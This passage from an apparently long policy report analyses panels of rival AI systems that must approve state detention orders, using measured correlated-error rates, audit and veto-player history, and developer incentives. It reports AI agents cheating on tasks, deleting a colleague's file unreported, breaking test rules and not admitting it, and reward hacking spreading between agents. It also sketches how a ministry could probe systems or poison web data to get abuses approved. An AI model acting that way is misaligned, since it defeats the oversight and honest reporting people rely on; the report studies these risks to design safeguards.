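Testing can't establish whether an airliner's systems fail independently. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can justify assuming independence where failures must be extraordinarily rare. A test lasting a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years. A panel is easier to test, because it would quickly become clear whether its systems all failed together in 0.1 or 5 per cent of cases. In a thousand invented abusive files, independent systems would all fail on about one, and systems with the common cause on about fifty. The result would be useful to a legislature if the invented files resembled the ones a determined ministry would send, but that resemblance is hard to achieve.

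### A network with several programs and one vote

Ethereum, a public blockchain, depends on agreement among programs that separate teams wrote. Its participants, called validators, deposit money and vote on each new block of transactions. A block becomes final, and so practically irreversible, when validators with two thirds of the deposits support it. Each validator runs a program called a client and can choose among several, including Prysm and Lighthouse.

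Under the two-thirds rule, the effect of a faulty client depends on the share of deposits held by the validators using it. If they hold more than a third, the client's failure can stop the network from finalising anything, which is a false refusal by the whole network. If they hold more than two thirds, the client could finalise an invalid record, which is a false approval.

On 4 December 2025, a fault overloaded nearly all the computers running Prysm. *Mainnet postmortems*, by Prysm's developer, Offchain Labs, records that participation fell as low as 75 per cent and the network missed 248 of 1,344 scheduled blocks over about four and a half hours. The share of missed blocks peaked above 30 per cent, according to *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025), but the network never stopped finalising. The other clients did not have the fault, and Prysm's share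 was too small to block agreement.

In May 2023 the outcome was worse. Some clients handled a flood of outdated votes by repeating demanding calculations, and both Prysm and another client, Teku, ran into trouble. Participation fell to 40 per cent one day and to about 31 per cent the next, although Prysm had only about a third of the network. Finality stopped for around 25 minutes and then for about an hour. Lighthouse kept working because it discarded the troublesome votes. Offchain Labs called this the better choice at the time, but noted that it could have caused trouble if the network had split into rival versions of the record. The clients' designers had prepared for different dangers, and that difference helped more than the number of teams did.

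Variety can also shrink without anyone intending it. After the 2025 fault, Lighthouse may have held more than 56 per cent of the network. According to a discussion of *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, few validators using one relay service had switched clients after the failure. Each operator has reasons to pick a popular, well-tested client, but the whole network bears the risk. A panel could avoid this by giving each developer one seat. But if two of the three developers built their systems on the same underlying model, that model would in effect have two votes, enough to win under a majority rule.

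### Two auditors and one signature

A company pays its own auditor, much as a ministry might pay the developers on its panel. France has required some companies to have two auditors since 1966, and in 1984 it extended the requirement to every company that publishes accounts for a whole group. In these joint audits, two separate firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign a single report for which both are liable.

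Requiring a second auditor's signature sometimes matters. In 2002 Salustro, a smaller French firm, rejected an accounting treatment at the media company Vivendi that its fellow auditor Arthur Andersen had allowed. The French markets regulator eventually supported Salustro.

But a rule that two parties must agree doesn't guarantee that each judges independently. *Joint Audit* (Ratzinger-Sakel, Audousset-Coulier and colleagues, 2013) reviews cases in which the second auditor added little. A French report in 1993 found that at 20 per cent of the 100 largest companies, both auditors belonged to the same network. The profession then banned the practice. In Denmark, which required joint audits of listed and state-owned companies from 1930 to 2004, one firm often billed more than 80 per cent of the fees. One auditor may also rely on the other's work instead of checking it, and a company can play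 two firms against each other to get the opinion it wants.

Denmark repealed its joint-audit requirement because legislators thought the cost unnecessary and assumed that a single auditor could take a more complete view. Studies of the repeal found that joint audits were associated with higher fees but not with better results on the usual measure, which is based on unexplained accounting adjustments that may disguise a company's profits. Kuwait ended its requirement in 2016, according to *Abolition of mandated joint-audit requirements*.

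France kept the rule, and French companies pay more for audits. The CFO's *Joint audits* reports that, after adjusting for differences between companies and their auditors, researchers found French companies paid on average 34.9 per cent more than British companies and 61.3 per cent more than Italian ones. Ratzinger-Sakel and colleagues caution that other national differences may explain part of such gaps. In Sweden, where joint audits were voluntary, one study found that companies that chose them had more cautious accounts and better credit ratings, but those companies may have been more careful to begin with.

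The detention panel avoids one of these weaknesses, because each system does the whole job and can't rely on another's work. This is closer to what accountants call a double audit, in which both firms do everything. Running an AI system two or three times costs little compared with hiring another accounting firm. But the French problem of two auditors from one network remains, since developers with different names may still share owners, data or a base model.

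### Deadlock and ways round it

A government that can't get three approvals has reasons to look for a route that needs fewer. The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto players" for the people or bodies who must agree before the status quo can change. In *Veto Players* (2002), he argues that change becomes harder as they become more numerous, more united internally and further apart in their views.

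Tsebelis finds an early version of the idea in *The Federalist 62*, where Madison writes that the more two legislative chambers differ, the less likely they are to combine for a bad purpose. Madison saw this as a protection, but Tsebelis adds that it has a drawback. The differences that make three AI systems unlikely to approve the same abuse also make them less likely to approve the same proper order.

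Adding a veto player doesn't always make change harder. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) describes a new player as "absorbed" when its views lie between those of the existing players, because it then adds no further restraint. Suppose one system demands strong evidence before approving a detention and another accepts weak evidence. A third system with a middling standard adds no restraint, because any evidence that meets the strictest standard also meets the middling one. But the third system can still make careless mistakes, so it may add false refusals without adding protection.

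Tsebelis argues that whether stability is good depends on whether the status quo deserves protection. In the case of the organiser, who is still free, it does. But if a surveillance programme has already started, disagreement might leave it running. Approvals should therefore expire, and the ministry should need the panel's agreement to continue a programme but never to end one.

Governments can sometimes get around a veto. When French President François Mitterrand refused to sign decrees from the right-wing majority in parliament, the majority reintroduced them as ordinary bills, which he could not veto. A minister whose panel does not agree could likewise use ordinary criminal charges, which is what the rule's designers want if courts and lawyers can examine them. The rule would fail if the police began inventing charges because the emergency route had become too slow.

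Governments may also abandon unanimity. For years the member states of what became the European Union decided unanimously, even where their treaties allowed a vote. The Single European Act of 1987 introduced voting by large majorities, hundreds of laws followed, and the states completed their single market within five years. Tsebelis also expects judges and officials to make policy themselves when elected bodies can't act. In the worst cases, he argues, a presidential system that can't solve its problems may give way to military rule. A panel confined to a few grave actions is unlikely to cause that by itself, but one that blocked the response to a real uprising might give an ambitious general an excuse to seize power.

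The pressure to weaken the rule may be greatest under an honest government. Suppose only 10 of a ministry's 1,000 requests are abusive. If the systems' errors are independent, a panel of three that must approve unanimously would refuse nearly all 10, along with about 141 proper requests, so 93 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes. The minister could fairly criticise the rule by publishing these mistakes one by one. Requiring approval from four of five systems instead would reduce the mistaken refusals to about 22.

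## How often systems from rival developers fail together

In the invented example where three systems must all approve an order, they approved about fifty times as many abusive orders when their errors had a common cause as when their errors were independent. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often AI systems from different companies get the same questions wrong, and most of the results seem closer to the common-cause case than to the independent one.

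### How one error reaches every developer

Systems from rival developers can make the same mistake even if the developers never communicate, because the systems learn from many of the same sources. Much of their training text comes from the public web. If a legal commentary misreads an emergency statute, and student notes, blog posts and forum answers repeat the error, it can appear many times in every developer's training data.

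Developers also pay outside firms to write example answers and rate the models' answers, and one firm may work for several developers. If that firm tells its raters to prefer answers that respect official sources, three competing systems could all learn to trust police reports too much.

Some developers train a system on the answers of a rival's system, a practice called distillation. The new system picks up the rival's errors along with its knowledge. This can also happen by accident, because developers train on text from the web, which now includes a lot of AI-written text. Similar training methods can produce similar faults even from different data. For example, if every developer rewards answers that people rate highly, and people like to be agreed with, every system may learn to go along with a confident minister.

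Someone could also deliberately create a common cause of failure. A government or its supporters might publish thousands of pages describing the organiser's movement as armed, on sites that appear unconnected. Each developer that gathers text from the open web would take in some of these pages, and so would any system that searches the web while considering a request. This would be much easier than corrupting three companies, because nobody at any of them would have to take part. Developers filter their data, but filters designed to remove spam may all let through the same well-written propaganda.

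It is hard to say which of these routes matters most, because the main studies compare finished systems, which can show that errors overlap but seldom why. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suspect that training data, designs and production methods have converged, possibly with some distillation, but they call this an intuition.

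### Rivals that give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest survey, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both had picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

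When two models both missed a question on the smaller leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so choosing among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. One pair, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, gave the same answer on more than 99 per cent of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. A government that chose its panel by company name could easily include two nearly identical models without knowing it.

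Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. But on the smaller leaderboard, a typical increase in the accuracy of either model in a pair was associated with more than twice as much extra agreement on errors as sharing a company was.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different method. Two systems that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions even if their errors are independent, so raw agreement makes accurate systems look more alike than they are. Goel and colleagues developed a measure that corrects for this, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups.

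Harder questions explained little of this trend. It was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which gives some reason to suspect that the later stage of training contributes, where developers also teach a system what to refuse. Unusual designs did not seem to help much.

Advocates of a concurrence rule want panel members to match one another, and the ministry's own AI, in ability. But these findings suggest that the systems good enough to sit on the panel may also be the ones whose errors overlap most. Both studies used models from early 2025 or before, so they can't show whether the trend has continued.

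Kim and colleagues also tested a task that involves judgment. They had 20 models from five companies score how well job applicants' CVs fitted job descriptions, then simulated a market in which every firm advertises the same job and interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were unsuited to the job, so part of the agreement was correct, but the 20 rejections were not independent judgments.

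The relevant measure for a panel is how often its systems are wrong at the same time. Agreement on wrong answers is useful for detecting a shared source of error, but it can't measure how often systems fail together on yes-or-no detention requests, because two systems that are both wrong always agree.

### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) directly measured how often AI models fail together. Nine models from seven companies were given 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct. Individual models got between 28 and 36 per cent of the questions wrong.

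To express how much their errors overlapped, Kohli used a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. Interviewing ten members of one family tells a pollster less than interviewing ten strangers, and the formula estimates how many strangers the family is worth:

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges, and r is the average correlation between two judges' errors. If one judge's mistakes are unrelated to another's, r is 0 and nine judges count as nine independent votes. If the judges always err on the same questions, r is 1 and all nine count as one vote.

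Kohli found an average correlation of 0.391, which makes nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. At the same correlation, three judges would be equivalent to 1.68 votes and five to 1.95. No number of judges would be equivalent to more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, votes.

All nine models were right on 290 of the questions and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of questions that all nine got wrong would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. That figure would probably be higher for yes-or-no questions. On 22 of the 51 questions, the models split between two wrong answers, so their disagreement showed that there was an error. If a panel can only approve or refuse, models that are all wrong must give the same answer.

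Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and the closest pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each company, the remaining seven were worth 1.93 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike. The difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes on questions where at least 80 per cent of the people agreed.

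On the same measure, human judges were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three sets of questions, while the models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5. This supports the worry that replacing many officials with a few AI systems removes independent judgment as well as people. But the human figure is generous. Kohli estimated it by drawing ten answers to each question from the pool of a hundred, which treats people as interchangeable. Ten officials who trained at the same police academy might share many errors that this method would miss. Kohli also used the majority view of those same hundred people as the correct answer, which favours human judges.

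### What comparing pairs can't show

The Kish formula was designed for averages, so it says something about majority votes and much less about unanimity. Panel A below is the earlier panel whose systems share blind spots in pairs, tested on 1,000 abusive orders. Panel B matches it exactly in every pairwise figure:

| Outcome | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three systems wrong | 0 | 50 |
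| Exactly two wrong | 150 | 0 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 150 |
| None wrong | 850 | 800 |

If the errors are spread evenly among the systems, each system in both panels is wrong on 100 orders, and each pair is wrong together on 50. Every pair has the same correlation, so by Kish's formula both panels are worth about 1.6 independent votes. But if all three systems must approve an order, Panel A lets no abusive orders through and Panel B lets through 50.

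Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this can happen with any panel of three or more systems. The proof applies an old result in probability, which the table illustrates. Compared with Panel A, Panel B has 50 fewer orders for each of the three ways in which exactly two systems can be wrong, and 50 fewer on which none is wrong. It has 50 more on which all three are wrong, and 50 more for each of the three ways in which only one can be wrong. Each system's error rate is the same in both panels, and so is the rate at which each pair is wrong together. Pairwise correlations therefore cannot determine the joint failure rate, however much data is used to calculate them.

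Chen then measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed on the same question. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 questions (5.2 per cent) from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 3.0 and 8.1 per cent. Chen also fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between pairs of models, which predicted 2.1 per cent. A more detailed version that used every pair separately predicted 2.3 per cent.

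The gap grew with the size of the pool. For two models the prediction was exact, and for all 67 the real rate was about two and a half times as high. Chen explains this with a simple formula. Suppose a share s of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each model errs independently at a rate e. Then a pool of m models fails together at a rate of

s + (1 − s) × e^m

As m grows, the second part shrinks towards zero while the first part stays the same, as in the earlier example with a common cause.

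Chen's result is more worrying for a small panel, because three models are more likely to fail together than 67. All 67 models got the same 17 questions wrong, so any three of them failed together on at least those 17, and most trios would have failed together on others too.

The rate at which all the models failed together varied greatly with the kind of question. On 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed on five, or 7.9 per cent. On multiple-choice science questions, 52 models never all failed in 130 attempts. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the science questions and asked the models to write their own answers, every model was wrong on the same ten, or 12.7 per cent.

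Luck probably explains much of that difference. When a question has four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and at least one of 52 models will usually guess correctly. But three models that were all guessing would all be wrong 42 per cent of the time, so the multiple-choice result should not reassure anyone designing a small panel. A detention request has only two answers, so a system could refuse an abusive one by luck. But the work behind the answer, such as noticing that the police report has left out a message, is closer to the questions without options.

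### One right answer among fifteen

Law is closer to the panel's work than mathematics is. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on questions that law students and a legal team wrote and specialists checked. On 305 multiple-choice questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5 per cent of the time, while a majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3 per cent of the time. The weaker models outvoted the better ones, partly because models that erred chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

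Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A majority vote can't take advantage of this, since nobody can tell in advance which model will be right. A rule that lets any member of a panel block an order can, because one correct refusal is enough, however many other models are wrong. Had the 305 questions been abusive orders, a panel of all 15 models under this rule would have approved only five of them.

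Requiring every model to agree can block orders that should be approved. All 15 models were right on just 31.1 per cent of the questions. If the questions had been proper orders, nearly seven in ten would have been blocked by at least one model.

A panel of the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI would be more realistic than one of all 15 systems, several of which were weak. These three models missed 29, 40 and 43 of the questions respectively. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 0.2 per cent of the questions. The real figure must be at least 1.6 per cent, because every model missed the same five questions, and at most 9.5 per cent, the share that the Google model missed. By the same reasoning, at least one of the three was wrong on between 14 and 33 per cent. A panel with these error rates that had to agree unanimously would approve at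 least nine times as many abusive orders as it would if the errors were independent, and would still block at least one proper order in seven.

Manrique and colleagues looked at why nearly all the models failed the hardest questions, and some of the reasons would apply to a detention file. Two questions referred to an official resolution that the models had not been given. A ministry that withheld a document would put every panel member in the same position. Another question depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that may have been too recent for the models' training, and a government that kept the same model versions on its panel would create more such gaps each year. One of the questions that all 15 models missed concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree, so its official answer may not deserve to be treated as correct. Another near-universal failure was caused by a mistake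 in the question. Measured rates of joint failure therefore include some failures caused by faults in the tests.

The models did much worse when they had to write out their answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, no model scored above 0.45 for factual correctness, and about half of the legal provisions they cited were wrong or did not exist. If a panel's written reasons were equally unreliable, three approvals might rest on three different misreadings of the law, and a judge would have to check the citations before giving the agreement any weight.

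### Choosing systems that differ

Rival systems share some of their errors but not all, so a panel gains something by including more than one. Chen compared three answers from the same strong model with answers from three different models of similar accuracy. The error correlation was 0.80 between answers from the same model and 0.42 between answers from different models. By Kish's formula, the three answers from one model were equivalent to 1.15 independent votes, and the three from different models to 1.63. A ministry that asked one system three times would therefore have little more than one opinion. The mixed group was also right more often, by 2.7 percentage points on average.

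Tieman and Markou looked for a way to choose systems whose errors overlap less. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers in pairs with a file-compression program. Two texts that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than apart. They corrected this reduction for length and character frequency, then used the result to measure how similarly two models write. The measure requires no answer key, and the prompts were unrelated to the questions on which they later tested the models.

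They then picked the 200 most varied of all 501,942 possible groups of five. Under majority voting, those groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of equally accurate models. Correct answers rose from 71.6 to 72.4, and all five members were wrong together on 0.39 fewer questions per 100. These gains are modest, and Tieman and Markou think this is because current models don't offer much variety.

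When four of a group's five members had to agree, greater variety among them led the group to answer fewer questions, without making it more accurate on the ones it did answer. Failing to answer is a drawback in an ordinary adviser, but when a panel is deciding whether to detain an organiser, it means the organiser stays free.

Accuracy may matter more than variety. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim, which is close to two panel members both approving an abusive order. If each model wrongly accepts a share p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of r, both accept a false claim at a rate of

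p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If two models each have an error rate of 10 per cent and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will be wrong in 4.2 per cent of cases. Gorbett and colleagues found that the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The lower correlation would reduce shared errors to 3.3 per cent. Halving each model's error rate, with the correlation still at 0.36, would reduce them to 2.0 per cent.

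Their measurements fit this pattern. They tested 15 open-weight models from five families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity to tell whether it treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, mixing families cut shared acceptance of false claims from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another, shared acceptance rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent, even though the correlation fell. A state that chose a less accurate system for variety could end up with more false approvals. Some of these models were very small, so a panel of leading systems might gain more or less from mixing families.

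### Where rivals behave differently

The tests described so far measure what systems know or can work out. A panel also depends on what they are willing to do, and rivals can differ much more in this. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing results on how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that was asked to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

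Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. According to Faisal, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent. This wide range suggests that a developer's own training choices still make a large difference, and that shared data and methods do not fix how systems behave.

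Wide differences in reliability help a unanimity rule, because the members of a panel can't all fail together more often than the most reliable member fails alone. If a panel included GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, its members could not all cheat together more than 0.8 per cent of the time, whichever other systems were on it. This limit would not hold if only two of three systems had to approve, because the other two could outvote Astra.

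But the tracker reports each model separately, so it doesn't show whether models cheat in the same scenarios. Two models with rates of 0.8 and 8.0 per cent might both cheat in anywhere from none to 0.8 per cent of runs. Rates also vary as much within companies as between them. Google's models ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so a ministry would have to test the version it meant to use rather than rely on the developer's name.

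Models from rival developers behaved more alike in another set of tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports on exercises in which models had to break into simulated computer systems while obeying clear rules. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic each broke the rules in between 7.8 and 14.1 per cent of runs. AISI, the British government institute that ran the tests, asked models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. If rival systems share a tendency to treat a forbidden shortcut as allowed, asking each one to explain its approval might not reveal the problem.

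Systems that start out different can also become alike while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams on tasks with automatic checks and could see a record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated.

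In the detention example, no system receives the others' answers, and Vaid's results are a good reason to keep it that way. They also suggest caution about showing the systems past approvals. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more than twice as likely to cheat on a new problem, even when the new record was empty. If a ministry attached its past approvals to every new file as precedents, it might influence all three systems in a similar way. Vaid's agents were trying to pass automatic checks, not deciding whether to detain someone, so this remains a risk to test for.

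### From test questions to detention orders

These experiments show that errors overlap on sentences, sums, computer code and legal knowledge, and that willingness to cheat varies. None of them tested how rival systems would rule on an unlawful detention or whether they would help somebody seize power, so their joint failure rate on abusive orders could be lower or higher than any figure measured so far.

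Systems from rival developers could fail together less often on sensitive state actions than on exam questions, because developers can train them to refuse certain requests. A system that refuses whenever it is unsure needs less knowledge to stop an abuse than to answer an exam question. If approval must be unanimous, one developer that takes special care over emergency powers could lower the whole panel's failure rate.

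The main reason to expect a higher rate of joint failure than on exams is that a ministry chooses what to submit. Exam questions do not change in response to the models' weaknesses, but a minister with private copies of the three systems can test drafts of his request on them. He will need about 1,000 drafts on average if each has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting past all three, and about 20 if the chance is 5 per cent. Requiring the systems to agree can therefore offer little protection against somebody searching for a request that they will all wrongly approve, even if the average rate of joint failure over random cases looks tolerable.

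If the systems share a tendency to defer to officials, they could fail together even more often. A system may understand the law and still approve an abusive order because it gives too much weight to an official's word. A test of legal knowledge would not detect that, but running the whole panel on realistic detention files could. If the panel never failed together on 1,000 abusive files, its true rate of joint failure on files of that kind would probably be below 0.4 per cent. After 130 files without a joint failure, the true rate could still be nearly 3 per cent.

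Such a test needs cases with known answers, and lawyers often disagree about emergencies. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving each model a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models do so, a tester can detect their shared error without knowing the right answer. An inspector could ask each panel member whether a file shows that the organiser is planning violence and, in a separate session, whether it shows that she is not. If all three systems answered yes both times, their agreement would tell the inspector nothing about the organiser.

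The check can't find consistent errors. Three systems that all accept a forged message will answer yes to the first question and no to the second, just as they would if the message were real. To catch that, the inspector would have to plant forgeries in some of the test files and replace them each time a developer updated its system or learned what the old ones looked like.

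## Whether rivalry and ownership leave developers a reason to refuse

Madison relied on officials' self-interest to make them resist one another. On a panel of AI systems, that motive has to come from the developers. They decide how strict each system is, how much to spend on testing it against forged or selectively compiled files, and whether to loosen it after a minister complains, and each choice benefits or harms them.

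### Parties in place of branches

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (*Harvard Law Review*, 2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes doubted that Madison's motive works even on senators. Voters reward legislators for what their party achieves and seldom for protecting the powers of Congress, so a senator from the president's party gains little by exposing the president, while a senator from the other party may gain a lot. The branches therefore check each other mainly when different parties hold them. When one party holds both, the branches remain formally separate, but their members lose most of their motive to check each other.

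Some evidence on military force supports this view. In *Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force* (2005), the political scientists William Howell and Jon Pevehouse found that between 1945 and 2000 presidents used major force abroad less often when the opposing party was stronger in Congress. They found no such effect on minor uses of force. If the same pattern holds for domestic actions, even a hostile legislature may not try to stop the detention of one organiser.

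Party doesn't fully explain when legislators resist a president. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Supreme Court failed in a Senate where his party held more than three quarters of the seats. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) still expects members of Congress to protect their institution, and treats it as a breakdown when they do so only against presidents of the other party. But this partisan pattern seems to extend beyond the United States. Stephen Gardbaum, in an article that Election Law Blog summarises, argues that competition between parties matters in every form of government, and that the voting method affects how much competition there is.

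Commercial rivalry, the obvious substitute for party rivalry on a panel of AI systems, creates different incentives. An opposition party gains when the government loses, and its members have reason to fear being detained next, whereas developers gain at each other's expense and want the government as a customer. Google earns nothing when the interior minister fails to detain the organiser, and if it can win business by being more obliging than OpenAI, rivalry helps the minister.

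Developers would resemble parties more closely if they depended on different customers. One might earn most of its money from foreign companies that fear American surveillance, another from consumers and a third from defence ministries. An order that suited the third developer's customers could then drive away many of the first developer's customers. Selecting a panel with such differences would mean considering who pays each developer as well as how its system performs.

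### What a refusal costs

A panel contract would be small beside a leading developer's other business. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A contract worth $100 million would have been about 0.6 per cent of that. However, a ministry that buys AI for other purposes can threaten to withdraw that business as well as the panel fee.

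Liability should give developers a reason to refuse, since a company that helps to jail someone unlawfully may have to pay damages. But a government can remove that risk, even after the company has helped. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency asked American telephone companies for customers' call records without court orders. AT&T cooperated and a smaller company, Qwest, refused. Customers sued the companies that had helped with the agency's surveillance, but in 2008 Congress passed a law that protected those companies from such lawsuits. Qwest's former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, alleged that the agency had punished Qwest by withholding contracts, though he made the claim while defending himself against charges of insider trading.

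Approving a harmful action can damage a developer's reputation only if people find out about it. Someone wrongly arrested can complain, but people under secret surveillance may never know that their messages were read. Developers therefore probably risk the least damage to their reputations when they approve secret programmes, where a mistake may harm the most people.

Staff learn of such work before customers do and are hard to replace. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and their protest led Google not to renew its contract. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work. A developer's staff could therefore restrain the state only if nobody else could do the work. Their influence may also shrink as AI takes over more of their jobs.

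Executives would rarely weigh these costs for a single order, because they don't see each file when it arrives. They weigh them when they decide how strict the system should be in general. A developer that expects refusals to be expensive will accept more false approvals in training, even if nobody orders the system to approve a particular detention.

### One willing supplier or every seat

The earlier comparison assumed that each system's error rate stays the same whether a ministry needs one willing supplier or every panel member's approval. In practice, requiring unanimous approval would also change the error rates, because it changes what a developer loses and achieves by refusing.

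Suppose a contract will bring a developer $100 million in profit. If its system approves an abusive order and the order takes effect, there is a one-in-five chance that the public finds out. Exposure would cost $150 million in lawsuits, lost customers and departing staff, so the expected cost of approving is $30 million. This calculation does not yet account for what the other developers do.

| Arrangement | Cost of refusing | Expected cost of approving | Cheaper choice |
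|---|---|---|---|
| Market: the ministry moves the contract to a rival | $100m | $30m | Approve |
| Panel: the developer keeps its seat whatever it answers | $0 | $30m | Refuse |
| Panel: a refusal carries a 50% risk of losing the seat | $50m | $30m | Approve |

When developers compete for a contract, one that refuses loses all of it, and the organiser still goes to jail because a rival prepares the order. The Pentagon, for example, recently looked for other suppliers after Anthropic refused its terms. Even an executive who cares about the organiser may conclude that refusing would only hurt the company. More rivals make this worse because each is another possible replacement.

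On a panel with secure seats, a rival can't win a developer's business by approving an order that the developer's system refused, because its approval has no effect without the others'. A refusal also stops the order, which gives an executive with moral objections a reason to refuse. Rivalry may even encourage refusal. If the ministry publishes the verdicts, a developer whose system refused an order that later caused a scandal can advertise that refusal to its rivals' customers.

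This all depends on who appoints the panel's members. With these figures, a developer loses more by refusing than by agreeing once the risk of losing its seat passes 30 per cent. If a minister could replace members at will, developers outside the panel would compete to look agreeable, and the market would return, though more slowly. Fixed terms would help, as would paying members for every answer, whether they agree or refuse.

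If developers' seats are secure, so that refusing carries no risk but approving does, their safest business decision is to supply a system that refuses nearly everything. The body that controls the seats therefore needs to test for false refusals too, and should be able to remove a system that fails. A court or a legislature with opposition votes would be less tempted than the ministry to misuse this power. If the ministry complained about false refusals, it would be hard to tell whether they were false or whether the ministry just disliked them.

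### Leaving the refusal to someone else

A developer on a panel also has to consider what the others will do. Suppose its seat is secure, but refusing still costs it $7.5 million because the ministry becomes less willing to give it other contracts. Suppose also that an abusive order that goes through costs each developer $30 million. Every developer would rather refuse than let the order through, but each would prefer that another developer refuse.

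The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Let *n* be the number of developers, *C* the cost of refusing and *L* the loss to each if nobody refuses. If every developer approves with the same probability *x*, the other developers all approve with probability *x*ⁿ⁻¹. Approving then has an expected cost of *L* × *x*ⁿ⁻¹, while refusing costs *C*. The developers settle where the two are equal:

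x = (C / L)^(1 / (n − 1))

Here *C* / *L* is 0.25. With three developers, each approves half the time, so all three approve and the order gets through 12.5 per cent of the time. With five, each approves about 71 per cent of the time and the order gets through nearly 18 per cent of the time. A single developer would always refuse, because it could not rely on anyone else to do so.

So if developers can leave the unpleasant work of refusing to one another, a larger panel may protect the organiser less than a small one, even if the systems never make an honest mistake. The calculation has another solution, in which one developer always refuses and the rest rely on it. The panel then protects the organiser no better than that developer would alone, and the ministry knows which developer to blame.

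Pennsylvania's executive council had the same weakness. Publishing each system's verdict, perhaps after a delay, would weaken the incentive to hide behind others. If customers and staff punished a developer for approving an abusive order even when a rival had blocked it, and this cost the developer more than $7.5 million, every developer would again do better to refuse. Publication would give the minister little new information to use against those who refuse, because he already sees the verdicts.

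### A stake, a vote and a power to cut off supply

The leading developers are tied together more closely than this report has so far assumed in treating them as separate companies with separate interests. Three kinds of tie matter, and they give different powers. A stake gives its owner a share of another company's gains and losses, while a vote gives some say over what that company does. A supply contract may let one company cut another off from something it can't work without, whether or not it owns any shares.

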